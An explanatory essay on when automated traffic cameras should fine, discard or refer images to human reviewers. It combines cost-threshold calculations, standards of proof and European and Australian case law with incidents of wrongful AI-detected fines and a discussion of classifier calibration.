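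A system may refer an image to a human even when the model's confidence is 0.99. Schuster (2024), in *Abstaining Machine Learning*, compares abstention with suspension of judgement, which philosophers describe as a neutral attitude to a question, distinct from belief and disbelief. At 0.99 the model is far from neutral. The system abstains because a mistake would do much more harm than a human check. If mistakes were less harmful or checks took more effort, it would act on the same evidence.

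Without a reviewer, the operator can only fine or discard. Fining is cheaper when p is above F/(F + M), which is 400/440, or about 0.909. At that probability, either choice costs about 36 on average. If a review costs more than about 36, referral is never worthwhile and the two thresholds merge into one.

| Change to the example | Discard below | Fine automatically above |
|---|---|---|
| None (400, 40 and 2) | 0.05 | 0.995 |
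| A wrongful fine costs 4,000 | 0.05 | 0.9995 |
| A missed offence costs 400 | 0.005 | 0.995 |
| A review costs 10 | 0.25 | 0.975 |
| A review costs 40 | 0.909 | 0.909 |

The harm from a missed offence does not affect the upper threshold as long as referral is worthwhile. Someone who becomes ten times more worried about drivers on their phones should send more of the doubtful images to reviewers, but has no reason to fine automatically on weaker evidence. Near the upper threshold, the alternative to an automatic fine is a review, and a reviewer who never errs will catch the offender anyway. The harm of missing a guilty driver has to be weighed against the harm of fining an innocent one only when review is unavailable or too expensive.

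### Chow's rule and unknown costs

C. K. Chow worked out the original rule for an abstaining recogniser before writing the 1970 paper that LIMPID cited. In *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate*, Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi (2019) credit Chow's 1957 paper with deriving the best possible classifier both when each abstention adds a fixed amount to the loss and when the share of abstentions is capped.

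In the basic version, all mistakes are equally bad, and the recogniser abstains if the probability of the most likely class is below a cut-off. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, relate this cut-off to the ratio (w_r − w_c)/(w_e − w_c), where w_r is the cost of rejecting a case, w_c the cost of classifying it correctly and w_e the cost of misclassifying it. If correct answers cost nothing, the ratio is the cost of a review divided by the cost of a mistake, and the recogniser should abstain whenever its chance of being wrong is higher than that. The camera rule applies the same test to each verdict, with a ratio of 2/400 before a fine and 2/40 before a discard.

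A cap on abstentions often describes a camera programme better than a price per abstention, because the operator employs a fixed number of reviewers. Shekhar and colleagues show that, under a cap, the model should abstain where p is closest to 0.5 if both kinds of mistake count equally. With costs of 400 and 40, the most useful images to review are those near 0.909, so a busy office uses its reviewers badly if it sends them the fifty-fifty cases first. A review saves about 34 on average near 0.909, compared with 18 at 0.5, where discarding the image has a lower expected cost.

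Guan and colleagues point out that in real applications we usually don't know how much harm each outcome does. Their method avoids the need to know by separately limiting how many positive and how many negative cases the model may decline to decide. Someone still has to choose the two limits. In their experiments that weighted the two kinds of mistake unequally, they set a tighter limit for positives because they assumed that missing a positive was worse. That assumption makes sense for a disease, but with fines a false positive is usually worse, so an operator who copied a medical classifier's settings could guard more against the less serious mistake.

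### Proof beyond reasonable doubt

The size of a fine is a poor measure of the harm it does when issued wrongly. In New South Wales, NRMA's *Mobile phone detection cameras* puts the standard penalty for an individual at 434 dollars, close to the 400 in the example. The state can refund that money, but it can't easily make up for the time, worry and legal fees of contesting the fine. Demerit points can also make a driver lose their licence, and sometimes their job. The Queensland driver in CarExpert's report faced a 1,161-dollar fine and four points for having a phone on his lap, although the photographs on the notice showed it mounted on the windscreen.

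Under criminal law, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, a standard that reflects how bad a wrongful penalty is. Courts generally refuse to turn this standard into a number. A court has no infallible reviewer to consult, so the standard's nearest equivalent in the cost model is the single threshold F/(F + M). The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is 10/11, the same 0.909 as in the example.

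The number of mistakes of each kind depends on which cases come in as well as on the threshold. The ratio therefore does not fix how many guilty people go free for each innocent person punished, as Michael DeKay explained in a 1996 article on Blackstone's ratio. If a court with a threshold of 0.909 hears a thousand cases, each with a 0.95 probability of guilt, it convicts everyone, including fifty innocent people, and no guilty person goes free.

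Most traffic fines also never reach a court, so a driver who pays to avoid the trouble never benefits from the standard of proof used at trial. In Queensland, such a driver can be fined on an officer's reasonable belief alone. This is a good reason to apply something close to the trial standard before sending the notice, especially if no human has looked at the picture.

A high probability isn't always proof. Suppose that 999 of the 1,000 spectators at a stadium got in without paying. Few people would want a court to convict a randomly chosen spectator on that figure alone. It describes the crowd and gives no information about what that particular spectator did. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen made a similar example famous in the 1970s.

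Base rates can cause the same problem for a camera. Two equally clear photographs might each be 10,000 times as likely to come from a driver with a phone as from one without. At a site where one driver in fifty is holding a phone, p is 0.995, just high enough for an automatic fine. At a site where one driver in a thousand is holding one, p is only 0.909 and the image goes to a reviewer. The first driver loses the protection of a review because of what other people do on that road. Local base rates are useful for deciding which images to review, but for proof the operator would do better to require the same strength of evidence from the photograph everywhere.

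### How far the state may presume guilt

Under the European Convention on Human Rights, as in EU law, a traffic offence can count as criminal even if a country calls it administrative. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Öztürk v. Germany* (1984), the German authorities had accused a driver of what German law called a "regulatory offence" and billed him for his interpreter. The court held that he faced a criminal charge within the meaning of Article 6 of the Convention, which guarantees a fair trial and a free interpreter. It reasoned that the rule applied to all road users and that the penalty, though small, was meant to punish and deter.

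Judges disagreed about how far the protection of Article 6 should extend. One dissenter in the European Court of Human Rights argued that Öztürk had left it when he dropped his objection and accepted the fine. The majority's view has lasted. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened cases for the court, later applied that view to another breach of the German traffic rules and noted that the court had confirmed it in the *Lutz* case.

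Although Öztürk won his case, the court accepted that officials may punish minor offences as long as the person can then take the decision to a tribunal that offers the full guarantees. It did not require a judge, or any other human, to consider every fine beforehand. Automatic fining could fit that pattern if the tribunal examined the evidence afresh. If the tribunal simply trusted the classifier's score, nobody would apply the presumption of innocence.

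The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Lutz v. Germany* (1987) also helps to show how strongly a flag may suggest guilt. The authorities had dropped a traffic case because it was out of time, and the German courts refused to repay the driver's costs, saying he would probably have lost. The European Court found no breach of the presumption of innocence, because the German courts had described a suspicion without finding him guilty. Queensland's label for a flagged image, an offence "possibly detected by the system", also expresses only suspicion, but an automatic penalty notice could not stop there.

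In *Salabiaku v. France* (1988), the European Court of Human Rights considered laws that presume part of the case against the accused. Amosi Salabiaku had collected a trunk at a Paris airport and said he was expecting a parcel of food. The trunk contained cannabis, and French customs law presumed that anyone in possession of smuggled goods was responsible for them. The court said that states may use such presumptions within reasonable limits, which depend on what is at stake and whether the accused can still mount a defence. It found no violation because the French courts had weighed the evidence and not applied the presumption automatically.

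Several Australian presumptions about drivers look modest by this test. Under Queensland's *Transport Operations (Road Use Management) Act 1995*, a court presumes the vehicle in a phone-camera image was moving, or stationary but not parked, unless proven otherwise. ACT Hansard (2021), the record of the Australian Capital Territory's parliament, records the argument for the same rule there, which is that the cameras photograph cars on the road and the driver is best placed to show that a car was parked. New South Wales' *Road Transport Act 2013* also treats the person responsible for a vehicle as having committed certain camera-recorded offences, with exceptions and a procedure for naming someone else, and owners usually know who had the car.

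A New South Wales proposal, the *Road Transport Amendment (Mobile Phone Detection) Bill 2019*, went much further. If a photograph showed a driver holding an object, the court would have presumed that the object was a phone. Holding included resting the object on any part of the body, but not carrying it in a pocket or pouch. To avoid the fine, the driver would have had to show on the balance of probabilities that the object was something else.

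The government faced a real difficulty because a camera, unlike a police officer who stops a driver, can't inspect the object, as a government paper published by the NSW Parliament explained. Even an accurate photograph of something dark and rectangular may not let anyone prove what it was. Lawyers Weekly's *Why the mobile phone detection legislation won't work* overlooks this when it objects that if the technology were as accurate as the government said, few drivers would bother to challenge it, and the courts would not need protecting from them. But the prosecution normally has to overcome uncertainty about what the object was.

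Suppose a photo clearly shows a driver holding an object, but there is only a 0.7 chance that the object is a phone. The cost rule sends this image to a reviewer. Under the proposed presumption, the object would count as a phone unless the driver proved otherwise. Of a thousand such drivers, about 300 would be innocent and would have to prove it, perhaps weeks later, when the wallet or snack in the picture was gone. Phone records would not prove their innocence, because holding a phone without making a call can also be an offence.

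According to The House in Review's *In the House Wednesday 20 November 2019* (2019), the opposition asked whether the government had enough evidence to justify reversing the burden of proof, and the Greens wanted the clause removed. The upper house approved the bill in principle but postponed the amendments to the new year. The lawyer Avinash Singh, in *How do you defend a penalty notice*, tells drivers that the presumption became law in 2019. That appears to be wrong, because the proposed section, 139B, is not in the New South Wales Act as it stood in November 2025, and section 139A deals only with using photographs as evidence.

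### The phone on the steering wheel

Singh also acted for the driver in a New South Wales case that tested the ordinary standard of proof. On 20 June 2025, a camera near Byron Bay photographed a man whose phone was in a cradle on the steering wheel, and he was fined $410. Cardinal (2026) reports in *'Unreliable': AI Road Camera Case Thrown Out by Aussie Court* that the court dismissed the case because the prosecution could not prove beyond reasonable doubt that he was touching the phone. McCowen (2026) adds in *Aussies using AI loophole to beat huge fines* that the court also accepted Singh's fallback argument that even if the driver did touch the phone, it was in a mount. Both accounts rely on the winning lawyer, so they are better evidence of the result than of the judge's full reasoning.

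Everyone accepted that the object was a phone. The dispute was about contact with it and the rules on mounts, and a model that recognises phones very reliably could still be wrong about both. The 2019 presumption would not have helped the prosecution much, because it covered only an object that the photograph showed the driver holding.

The rules also depend on the driver's licence. McCowen explains that fully licensed drivers in New South Wales may use a properly mounted phone for calls, audio and navigation, while learner and provisional drivers may not use one at all. Identical photographs can therefore show an offence by one driver and lawful behaviour by another. The p in the cost rule is the probability of an offence, so a high score for "phone in use" can't be used as p until someone has checked the licence.

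Cardinal reports that Singh expects lawmakers to require that drivers get the benefit of any doubt about an AI-detected image. This would change little in court, where the prosecution must already prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. It would matter more if it applied before the notice was sent, when the driver has no lawyer and may not know that the image can be disputed.

### Should ten offenders escape?

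Blackstone's ratio has long had critics. Jeremy Bentham warned that a sentimental concern for the innocent could let criminals go unpunished. More recently, the philosopher Larry Laudan argued that the usual standard of proof gives too little weight to the people harmed by offenders who were wrongly acquitted. The legal scholar Daniel Epps argued in 2015 that tilting the system heavily towards acquittal can hurt even innocent defendants, because the public learns less from an acquittal and remains suspicious of them.

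Laudan's argument is weaker for cameras that detect phone use than for violent crime. A driver who habitually texts will pass more cameras. If each camera has an even chance of catching them, they have about a 97% chance of being caught at least once in five passes. One missed detection therefore does little to protect them in the long run.

The risk of a wrongful fine also adds up over repeated trips. If a harmless driver has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a wrongful fine on each trip and makes 500 trips a year past cameras, the chance of at least one that year is about 5%. For someone who drives daily with an unusual cradle, the risk may be much higher, because the model may make the same mistake every time. The second or third wrongful fine can also be much worse than the first if it takes the driver over the points limit, so it is wrong to treat every mistake as equally harmful.

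Supporters of enforcement can point to deaths and injuries in crashes involving handheld phones. The government paper published by the NSW Parliament lists at least 158 such crashes in New South Wales between 2012 and 2018, with 12 deaths and 212 injuries. According to the paper, the real numbers are probably much higher because phone use is hard to prove after a crash. An official quoted by carsales cited modelling that suggested the cameras could prevent roughly 100 fatal and serious crashes.

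These figures are difficult to turn into a cost for one missed offence. If drivers in the state committed ten million phone offences a year and each death counted as a loss of 5 million dollars, the recorded deaths would come to less than a dollar per offence, or about nine dollars if the true toll were ten times higher. Using nine dollars instead of 40 raises the discard threshold in the example from 0.05 to about 0.22. Including injuries would raise the cost, and so would including deterrence, since a fine can change the behaviour of people who never receive one.

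During three months of warning letters in South Australia, the number of drivers that cameras detected using phones fell from 1,300 a day to around 350, according to the Premier of South Australia's *Mobile phone use by drivers down with new cameras*. After six months of fines, it was below 200. These counts come from a handful of camera sites, so drivers may have put their phones down only there. But they suggest that much of the deterrent effect can come from being noticed, even before there is a penalty.

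None of this makes a strong case for letting the machine issue fines without human review. When reliable reviewers are available, saving more lives justifies more cameras and more referrals but doesn't change the upper threshold. The case would be stronger if a shortage of reviewers were keeping cameras switched off, but in Queensland automatic fines would barely have shortened the supplier's queue.

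### Someone to answer for the accusation

Another objection to automatic fines applies even when the driver is guilty, so a more accurate model wouldn't resolve it. A penalty notice accuses someone of breaking the law, and on this view a person should be prepared to defend and explain the accusation. Nobody can do that for a fine that no human has considered.

Defenders of automation can reply that institutions answer for decisions all the time. A transport department could name an official who approved the model, its threshold and its test results, and who would respond to complaints. Such an official may well be more useful to a driver than the initials of a clerk who looked at the picture for three seconds. But the official would be answering for a policy, and someone would still have to look at a driver's photograph if she asked why the department thinks the grey shape on her knee is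 a phone.

The cost model can represent this duty by adding a cost D to every automatic fine, whether it is right or wrong. The expected cost of an automatic fine is then (1 − p) × F + D. In the running example, setting D to 1 raises the upper threshold from 0.995 to 0.9975. If D is 2, the cost of a review, no probability is high enough and the system becomes clear-only. By contrast, raising the cost of a wrongful fine moves the threshold closer to 1 but never rules out automatic fines.

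So people who care about answerability only have to think it worth the cost of a review, not priceless. At two dollars each, reviews of all Queensland's 114,000 fines for 2024 would have cost 228,000 dollars. Real reviews may well cost more, but the calculation gives opponents of human review a specific figure to dispute.

Mercy can also justify a review. Suppose one guilty driver in fifty deserves a caution instead, perhaps because of an emergency, and that fining such a driver does 100 dollars' worth of harm. That averages two dollars per guilty driver, which is enough to pay for a review. But a reviewer can only be merciful if the law allows discretion and the reasons are visible, and a photograph rarely shows that the driver was calling an ambulance. Much of the mercy therefore has to come after the notice is sent, when the driver can explain. Discretion at that stage can be unfair too,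 because it favours people who write good letters.

Human inconsistency is a better argument for automation. Two reviewers can disagree about the same photograph, and the same reviewer may be stricter in the morning than in the afternoon. A frozen model gives the same file the same score every time. But if it misreads a certain kind of phone cradle or a dark seatbelt on a dark shirt, it will do so for every driver who has one, whereas a reviewer's lapse of attention affects one case.

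People also defend automatic fines because a few hundred dollars is not a prison sentence. This is a fair reason to allow simpler procedures, and both *Öztürk* and *Salabiaku* leave room for it. But a fine that is a nuisance to one household can cost another a week's food. And although a small wrongful fine does less harm than a large one, it is also less likely to be found and corrected, because an innocent person may rationally pay 434 dollars to avoid a day in court.

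Small fines also show why the threshold for fining shouldn't depend on costs alone. If a legislature cut the penalty until a wrongful fine cost only 20, with a review still at 2, the rule would allow automatic fines whenever the probability of a violation was above 0.9. Among drivers fined at just over that probability, about one in ten would be innocent. Few courts would call that proof beyond reasonable doubt, and a smaller fine doesn't make the evidence any stronger. The operator should therefore fix a minimum standard of proof first and use costs only to raise it. The operator can reasonably set the discard threshold by cost alone, because no driver has a right to see another one fined.

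## Which images the model should not decide

The cost calculation assumed that the operator knows the probability of an offence and that the reviewer is always right. Difficult images violate one or both assumptions. If a model gives a driver scratching his head the same high score as a driver on the phone, the operator has the wrong probability. If glare hides the seatbelt in a photograph, neither the model nor the reviewer can reliably tell whether the driver was wearing it.

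LIMPID's *Reliability for image recognition systems* lists four cases in which a classifier should abstain: unusual members of a known class ("in-distribution outliers"), members of a rare class, images unlike anything in the training data (*out-of-distribution images*), and very noisy images. Camera enforcement adds images on which careful people disagree and offences that depend on facts no picture shows.

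| Kind of case | Traffic example | Does the model's own score reveal it? | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual member of a known class | A driver holds an ice pack to her cheek | Often not | Refer, then add similar images to the training data |
| Rare class | A driver holds a phone flat under the chin | Rarely | Collect training data |
| Out-of-distribution image | A pedestrian's T-shirt fills the frame | Often not | Discard if there is no vehicle, otherwise refer |
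| Very noisy image | Glare hides the seatbelt | Sometimes | Try another frame, then discard |
| Careful people disagree | A dark shape lies on the driver's lap | Only if the training labels recorded the disagreement | Ask two reviewers separately and discard if they differ |
| Fact outside the picture | The driver has a medical exemption | No | Check the records or ask the driver |

### When a reviewer knows more than the model

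Only some of these rows include referral because a reviewer can improve on the model in just two ways. The reviewer may have better judgement, since most adults can recognise an ice pack even if they have never seen one in a traffic photograph. The reviewer may also have more information, such as a second frame, the vehicle register or a letter from the driver. A reviewer with neither advantage will do no better than the model on the same unreadable picture.

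The cost model can include this. Suppose the reviewer can settle only a share s of a certain kind of image and discards the rest. If the operator would do better to discard an image than to fine without a review, referring it saves s × p × M and costs R. With the earlier figures of 40 for a missed offence (M) and 2 for a review (R), an image with an even chance of showing an offence (p = 0.5) is worth referring only if s is above 2/20, or 10%. If p is 0.2, s has to be above 25%. If nobody can read the image, s is zero and the operator loses the full cost of the review.

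The loss is far greater if the reviewer feels obliged to give an answer. If a reviewer guesses at random on a thousand unreadable images, half of them from real offenders, about 250 innocent drivers receive fines. Discarding the whole batch would let 250 more offenders go, but it would produce no wrongful fines, and at the earlier prices it would cost 20,000 instead of 112,000. The reviewer's guesses would also carry an officer's approval, which makes them harder to challenge than a machine's guesses.

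### A hand at the ear, with no phone in it

In October 2023 a Dutch camera on the A2 motorway photographed Tim Hanssen with a hand beside his head. He was fined 380 euros, plus 9 euros in administrative costs, for holding a phone, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 860*. Hanssen, who develops image-analysis software, says he was scratching his head. He appealed and was still waiting for the outcome when Slashdot's *AI Expert Falsely Fined By Automated AI System* (2024) relayed the story the following February.

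Hanssen suspected that the software had learned to treat a hand near the head as a sign of a phone. He had not tested the police system, but an experiment he described makes his explanation plausible. In it, a model labelled an object a pen when someone held it in the hand and a toothbrush when it was close to the mouth.

A calibrated score might not expose such a mistake. Calibration means that, of the cases scored 0.95, about 95% are real offences. Suppose that 95% of drivers with a hand at their ear are holding a phone. A model that looked only at the hand's position could score them all 0.95 and be perfectly calibrated, even though drivers who were only scratching would get the same score. LIMPID notes more generally that even a calibrated confidence score does not cover all four of its cases.

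This image should go to a human because a careful reviewer can settle the case from the picture. According to one report collected by the AI Incident Database, Hanssen appears at first glance to be on the phone, but a closer look shows an empty hand. The report says the person who checked the photo missed this. The check failed because the reviewer didn't look closely enough.

In July 2025 another Dutch driver was fined 439 euros, this time for holding an ice pack to her face after having her wisdom teeth out. She told reporters that the pack was much bigger than a phone and that her phone was visible in its holder, according to PetaPixel's *Dutch Woman Fined $500 After Traffic Camera Mistakes Ice Pack for Phone* (2025). She planned to contest the fine. If her description is right, a reviewer could have cleared her by noticing the phone in its holder. A classifier trained to find phones near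 faces may never have learned to reason that way.

Several years earlier, a Chinese driver received a fine and two penalty points for scratching his face, as ZME Science reported. Each case is unusual, but people touch their faces constantly, so an operator can predict that some will do so in front of a camera. The operator should add each mistake that a reviewer catches to the training data with the correct label, or reviewers will keep correcting the same one.

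### Rare offences that the model clears

A whole class of images can also be rare, because offences are rare and some ways of committing them are much rarer. Suppose a developer has a million training photographs, of which a thousand show a driver using a phone, and in twenty of those the driver is holding it flat under the chin to talk on speaker. Wrongly clearing all twenty adds only twenty errors in a million, so training does little to correct them.

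The model is likely to give these drivers a low score, so the system will discard their images like any other low-scoring image. Drivers who escape a fine won't complain, so complaints won't reveal these errors. Referral can't solve the problem either, because the score doesn't distinguish these images from the hundreds of millions of others that the software clears. Random checks are also a poor way to find them. If twenty in every million cleared images show the missed offence, a reviewer who checks 10,000 will find an average of 0.2.

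The operator needs more examples of the rare class. Staff could pose in parked cars with phones in unusual positions, in different light and behind different windscreens. Posed pictures don't quite match real traffic, but a few thousand would give the model far more to learn from than twenty chance photographs. The developer can also give mistakes on the rare class more weight during training, although that works badly if there are so few examples that the model memorises them.

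LIMPID connects underrepresented groups with biased training samples, which can also make error rates unequal between groups of drivers.

### A pedestrian with a number plate

David and Paula Knight, of Surrey, received a £60 fine in 2021 for driving in a bus lane in Bath, though they had not been in the city that day. The photograph showed a woman walking along the lane in a T-shirt with the word "KNITTER" on it. The Knights' van had the registration KN19 TER. Bath and North East Somerset Council confirmed that it withdrew the notice when it learned of the mistake, according to ITV News' *Couple fined for driving in Bath bus lane* (2021).

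By then the fine had risen to £90 because the couple had not paid within 30 days. Paula Knight said that "obviously no one had looked at the picture" (Shah, 2021, *Couple fined after bus lane camera photographs text on woman's top*). This is a fair inference, since the picture had no vehicle in it.

That mistake was in reading the plate, but a classifier that detects offences has the same weakness. It has to assign every image to one of the classes it knows, even an image that belongs to none of them. A typical two-class network computes one number for each class, say a for "offence" and b for "no offence", and turns them into a score with the formula 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)). The score depends only on the difference between a and b. It is about 0.993 when a is 21 and b is 16, and also when a is 1 and b is −4, even though the second image resembles neither class very strongly. LIMPID's case against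 trusting confidence scores rests partly on 2015 work by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, in which networks gave high-confidence predictions for unrecognisable images.

A person would have spotted the T-shirt immediately, so referral would have worked. But it would have wasted the reviewer's time, because a second program could check whether the frame contains a vehicle and discard the image if it doesn't. Comparing the make and colour in the photograph with the vehicle register would also catch many ordinary misread plates. These checks use information the plate reader didn't have, and they leave the reviewer free for images that take some thought.

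If strange images keep arriving, the operator should adapt the model to them. This can happen when the operator moves a camera to a bridge with a steeper angle, or when a new type of windscreen becomes common, and thousands of ordinary drivers may suddenly look unfamiliar to the model. Statisticians call this covariate shift, which means that the mix of images changes but the rule linking an image to the right answer stays the same. LIMPID's remedy is transfer learning, which means adapting a model trained on one set of images to work on another. Until the model has been adapted, the operator should stop it from deciding any cases at that site. Sending them all to reviewers would be justified only for as long as it takes to collect and label enough new images.

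### Glare, rain and blocked views

Milly Bartlett, a driver in Western Australia, was fined 550 dollars and given eight demerit points for a seatbelt offence. She says that she was wearing the belt, but that strong sunlight made it look white in the black-and-white photograph, so it blended into her top. She had appealed and was waiting for a decision when McArthur described her case in *Man wins seatbelt fine court battle as AI traffic cameras face scrutiny* (2026).

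Noise often moves a score towards the middle, where a threshold can catch it. A blurred phone, for instance, looks somewhat like a phone and somewhat like a shadow. But glare can make a seatbelt invisible against a white shirt, so that a driver wearing one looks just like a driver without one. The score for a violation may then be high, and a human reviewer may be equally sure that the driver wasn't wearing a seatbelt.

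So the first thing to try is another picture. Queensland's cameras take several of each vehicle, and the belt may be visible in one where the reflection has moved. But frames taken a fraction of a second apart share the same sun and the same shirt, so extra ones help less than independent frames would. If glare hides the belt in 20% of frames, it would hide the belt in all of three independent frames less than 1% of the time, but for these frames the figure could be close to 20%. A second camera at a different angle would help more than ten extra frames from the first.

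LIMPID suggests passing very noisy images through a denoiser, software that removes rain streaks, grain or blur, before classifying them. This can bring out a faint edge in the raw image, but it can't recover a belt that the sensor never recorded. Under the data processing inequality, a general result in information theory, no calculation on a picture alone can yield more information about the scene than the picture holds. A denoiser that draws a clean shirt over a white patch bases it on what shirts usually look like.

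Denoised images are acceptable for deciding which cases deserve a closer look, but not as evidence against a driver, who is entitled to have any fine based on what the camera recorded rather than on a second model's prediction. An operator who uses a denoiser should therefore show reviewers the original alongside the cleaned version, and let them issue a fine only if the original supports it.

If no frame shows the belt area clearly, the case should be dropped, because a human reviewer can't see a belt in a patch of white glare either. Drivers without belts will then escape penalties at certain hours on certain roads. Moving the camera or fitting a filter over the lens may help catch them.

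### Images on which careful people disagree

People can disagree about what even a sharp photograph shows. Suppose three of five trained staff call a dark rectangle on a driver's thigh a phone, and the other two call it a wallet. If the developer keeps only the majority answer, the image will be labelled as a phone, and the model may learn to give such shapes a score near 1. Recording the answer as 0.6, the share who saw a phone, gives the model a chance to learn that the picture is doubtful.

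Even then, 0.6 is the share of staff who said "phone", which is not quite the probability that the object was a phone. All five people may be relying on the same ambiguous edge, so a majority vote may add little evidence. Asking twenty more people would estimate the share who say "phone" more precisely, but it would not show what was on the driver's lap.

It is still worth having two reviewers who can't see each other's answers, because disagreement between them shows that a case is doubtful. If one careful person sees a phone and another doesn't, the prosecution would struggle to prove the offence beyond reasonable doubt. The operator should then discard the case rather than ask a third reviewer to break the tie, which would mostly turn a doubtful case into a fine.

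People can also agree on what a picture shows but disagree about the rule. Two reviewers may both see a finger resting on a mounted phone but differ over whether that counts as using it. Someone with legal authority can settle the question for all similar images with one decision, much as Aventura did when it chose the painted stop line as the edge of the junction. If each picture went to a different reviewer instead, the outcome would depend on who reviewed it.

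### Facts that no picture shows

A driver may have done nothing wrong even when the seatbelt photograph is sharp, the model has classified it correctly and the reviewers all agree. A medical exemption is the simplest example, because a clerk or a computer can look it up in the register before anyone sends a notice.

Making way for an ambulance is a harder case because no register records it, though a longer video or a wider view might. An anonymous Slashdot commenter said he got a Dutch red-light fine after an ambulance forced him into the junction. He said that the authorities cancelled it after he appealed and that the video clearly supported him. Nobody can check the story, but it illustrates how footage of the seconds before the offence would settle such a case. A cropped still of the windscreen leaves those seconds out.

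The 2026 Queensland case of Hugo Burton depended on what the driver knew. Burton was fined after a camera above the M1 in Brisbane recorded his passenger with a seatbelt under one arm. The passenger had slipped it there during the trip. In court in January, Burton argued that he couldn't safely keep checking his passenger on a motorway. Magistrate Kerry Magee agreed, finding that the transport department had not ruled out that he "honestly and reasonably believed" the belt was properly on.

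The picture was accurate, because the belt was under the passenger's arm, though McArthur's article presents the ruling as casting doubt on the cameras' reliability. Even a perfect classifier would have flagged the image. Referring it to a perfect human reviewer with the same still would have changed nothing, because a single still can't show when the belt moved or whether the driver noticed.

Only the driver could supply the missing information. The department could write to ask for an explanation before imposing a penalty, although some guilty drivers would lie and the department often couldn't tell. It could also stop fining drivers in such cases. Magee said the prosecution would "have some difficulty" with any case where the passenger's belt had stayed fastened. A magistrate's view does not bind other courts, but an operator who expects to lose such cases shouldn't count on drivers paying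 to avoid a hearing. The higher the model's confidence that a passenger's belt is fastened but under the arm, the stronger the reason not to issue an automatic fine.

### The HADECS3X speed cameras

In England, a fault in HADECS3X speed cameras led to wrongful penalties even though the cameras may have measured every car's speed correctly. These cameras enforce variable limits, which change with the traffic and are shown on overhead signs. They don't use a classifier to interpret what a driver is doing, but the same kind of fault could occur in any system that combines a camera with data from another source.

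After an upgrade in 2019, the cameras could enforce a different limit from the one on the signs. Highways News' *National Highways admits to thousands of drivers being incorrectly fined for speeding* gives the example of a driver who sees a sign for 60 mph while the camera, about ten seconds behind, is still enforcing the old limit of 40. GB News' *Major speed camera error could lead to £2,500 payouts* instead describes the problem as the loss of a ten-second grace period that drivers should get after a change. Both accounts may be right, since Lightwood said in *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network*, a ministerial statement to Parliament in December 2025, that some drivers had too little time to respond to a new limit and that others triggered the camera after the limit had already changed.

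Suppose a car passes a 60 mph sign at 55 mph. The camera measures the speed correctly but compares it with a limit of 40 mph and records an offence. Any score computed from the speed reading or a picture of the car would be close to 1, because the car was clearly going faster than 40. At 59 mph, still within the posted limit, the score would if anything be higher. The error is in the limit the camera used, which can't be checked from the car's speed or its photograph.

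Average accuracy would not have revealed the fault either. National Highways, the state-owned company that runs the roads, found about 2,650 false activations since 2021, out of roughly six million on the affected cameras. About 99.96% of activations were free of this fault, which is better than the 99.5% needed for an automatic fine in the earlier cost example. That high average did not protect law-abiding drivers who passed during the few seconds when the fault occurred.

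Human review did not reliably catch the error either. The government's guidance page, *National Highways variable speed camera anomaly*, says that the police examine the evidence before deciding whether to prosecute. An officer who received a clear photograph, an accurate speed and the wrong limit would have had no reason to doubt the case. In an exchange reproduced by Westminster Brief, a minister told the House of Lords that the problem came from "the interaction of two systems", and the officer saw the output of only one of them.

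Outside information exposed the fault. Some drivers used dashcam footage to prove that they had been driving below the limit shown on the sign, GB News reported. Avon and Somerset Police flagged a single case to National Highways in January 2025, and the company at first thought it was a local problem on the M5, according to Auto Express' *Thousands of drivers wrongly fined in major UK speed camera malfunction*. The fault affected 154 cameras.

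National Highways' *Fix being rolled out after variable speed camera anomaly* (2025) announced a "data check", which Highways News describes as extra camera data that lets police forces filter out faulty captures. A simpler safeguard would be to compare the camera's log with the sign's and discard every activation within, say, twenty seconds of a change in the limit, however convincing the picture. A few real speeders would escape, but the rule needs no judgement about individual images.

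The data check was not enough to keep the cameras in use. Further tests found another possible fault from the same 2019 upgrade, this one in how the cameras activate in certain circumstances. The Home Office revoked their type approval, the official certification they needed for enforcement. Ames (2026), in *Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence*, quotes the roads minister's statement of November 2026, in which the minister also said that National Highways was ending its arrangement with the supplier, Verra Mobility, to use the cameras for enforcement. Withdrawing the whole device is a drastic form of abstention, but once nobody can tell which of its records are sound, there is no sensible way to choose which ones to refer.

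## Measuring how doubtful an image is

No score computed from a photograph could have exposed the wrong speed limit in the HADECS3X cameras. Software has a chance of detecting glare, an odd pose or an unfamiliar scene, because these change the picture. Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, separate two reasons to abstain. A model can decline cases on which it is likely to make a mistake, such as a dark shape on a driver's lap (*ambiguity rejection*), or cases that look very different from its training data, such as a pedestrian's T-shirt (*novelty rejection*). A score that is good at finding one kind of case is often poor at finding the other.

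### How a network produces a probability

An image classifier processes a photograph in layers. The second-to-last layer summarises the picture as a list of numbers called *features*, often several hundred. For each class, the final layer multiplies the features by learned weights and adds up the results to get a number called a *logit*. The *softmax* function then raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, so that they add up to 1. With two classes, this is the formula given earlier for the T-shirt example, which depends only on the difference between the logits.

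Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the correct class on labelled images. It does not directly limit the probability a classifier gives for an image unlike any of them. Suppose a picture produces a logit difference of 3, which gives a probability of 0.953. If an unfamiliar picture produces the same pattern of features at twice the strength, the difference doubles to 6 and the probability rises to 0.998, even though the second picture may be further from the training data. *VOLTA* (2026) cites earlier work showing that softmax probabilities can be arbitrarily high on unfamiliar images.

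The final layer also discards information. If a network has 512 features and two classes, its probability depends on a single weighted sum of those features. Two pictures with very different features get the same score if their sums match. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, call this a structural blind spot of the *maximum probability*, the probability of whichever class the model chooses. An ice pack might have very different features from a phone and still produce the same sum.

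### Calibration and temperature scaling

A calibrated model is right about 90% of the time when its score is 0.9. The usual measure of how far a model is from being calibrated is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). To calculate it, a developer sorts test images into bins by score, finds the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of images. Suppose one bin has 800 images with an average score of 0.99, and the model is right on 90% of them. The only other bin has 200 images with an average score of 0.70, and the model is right on 60%. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 0.092.

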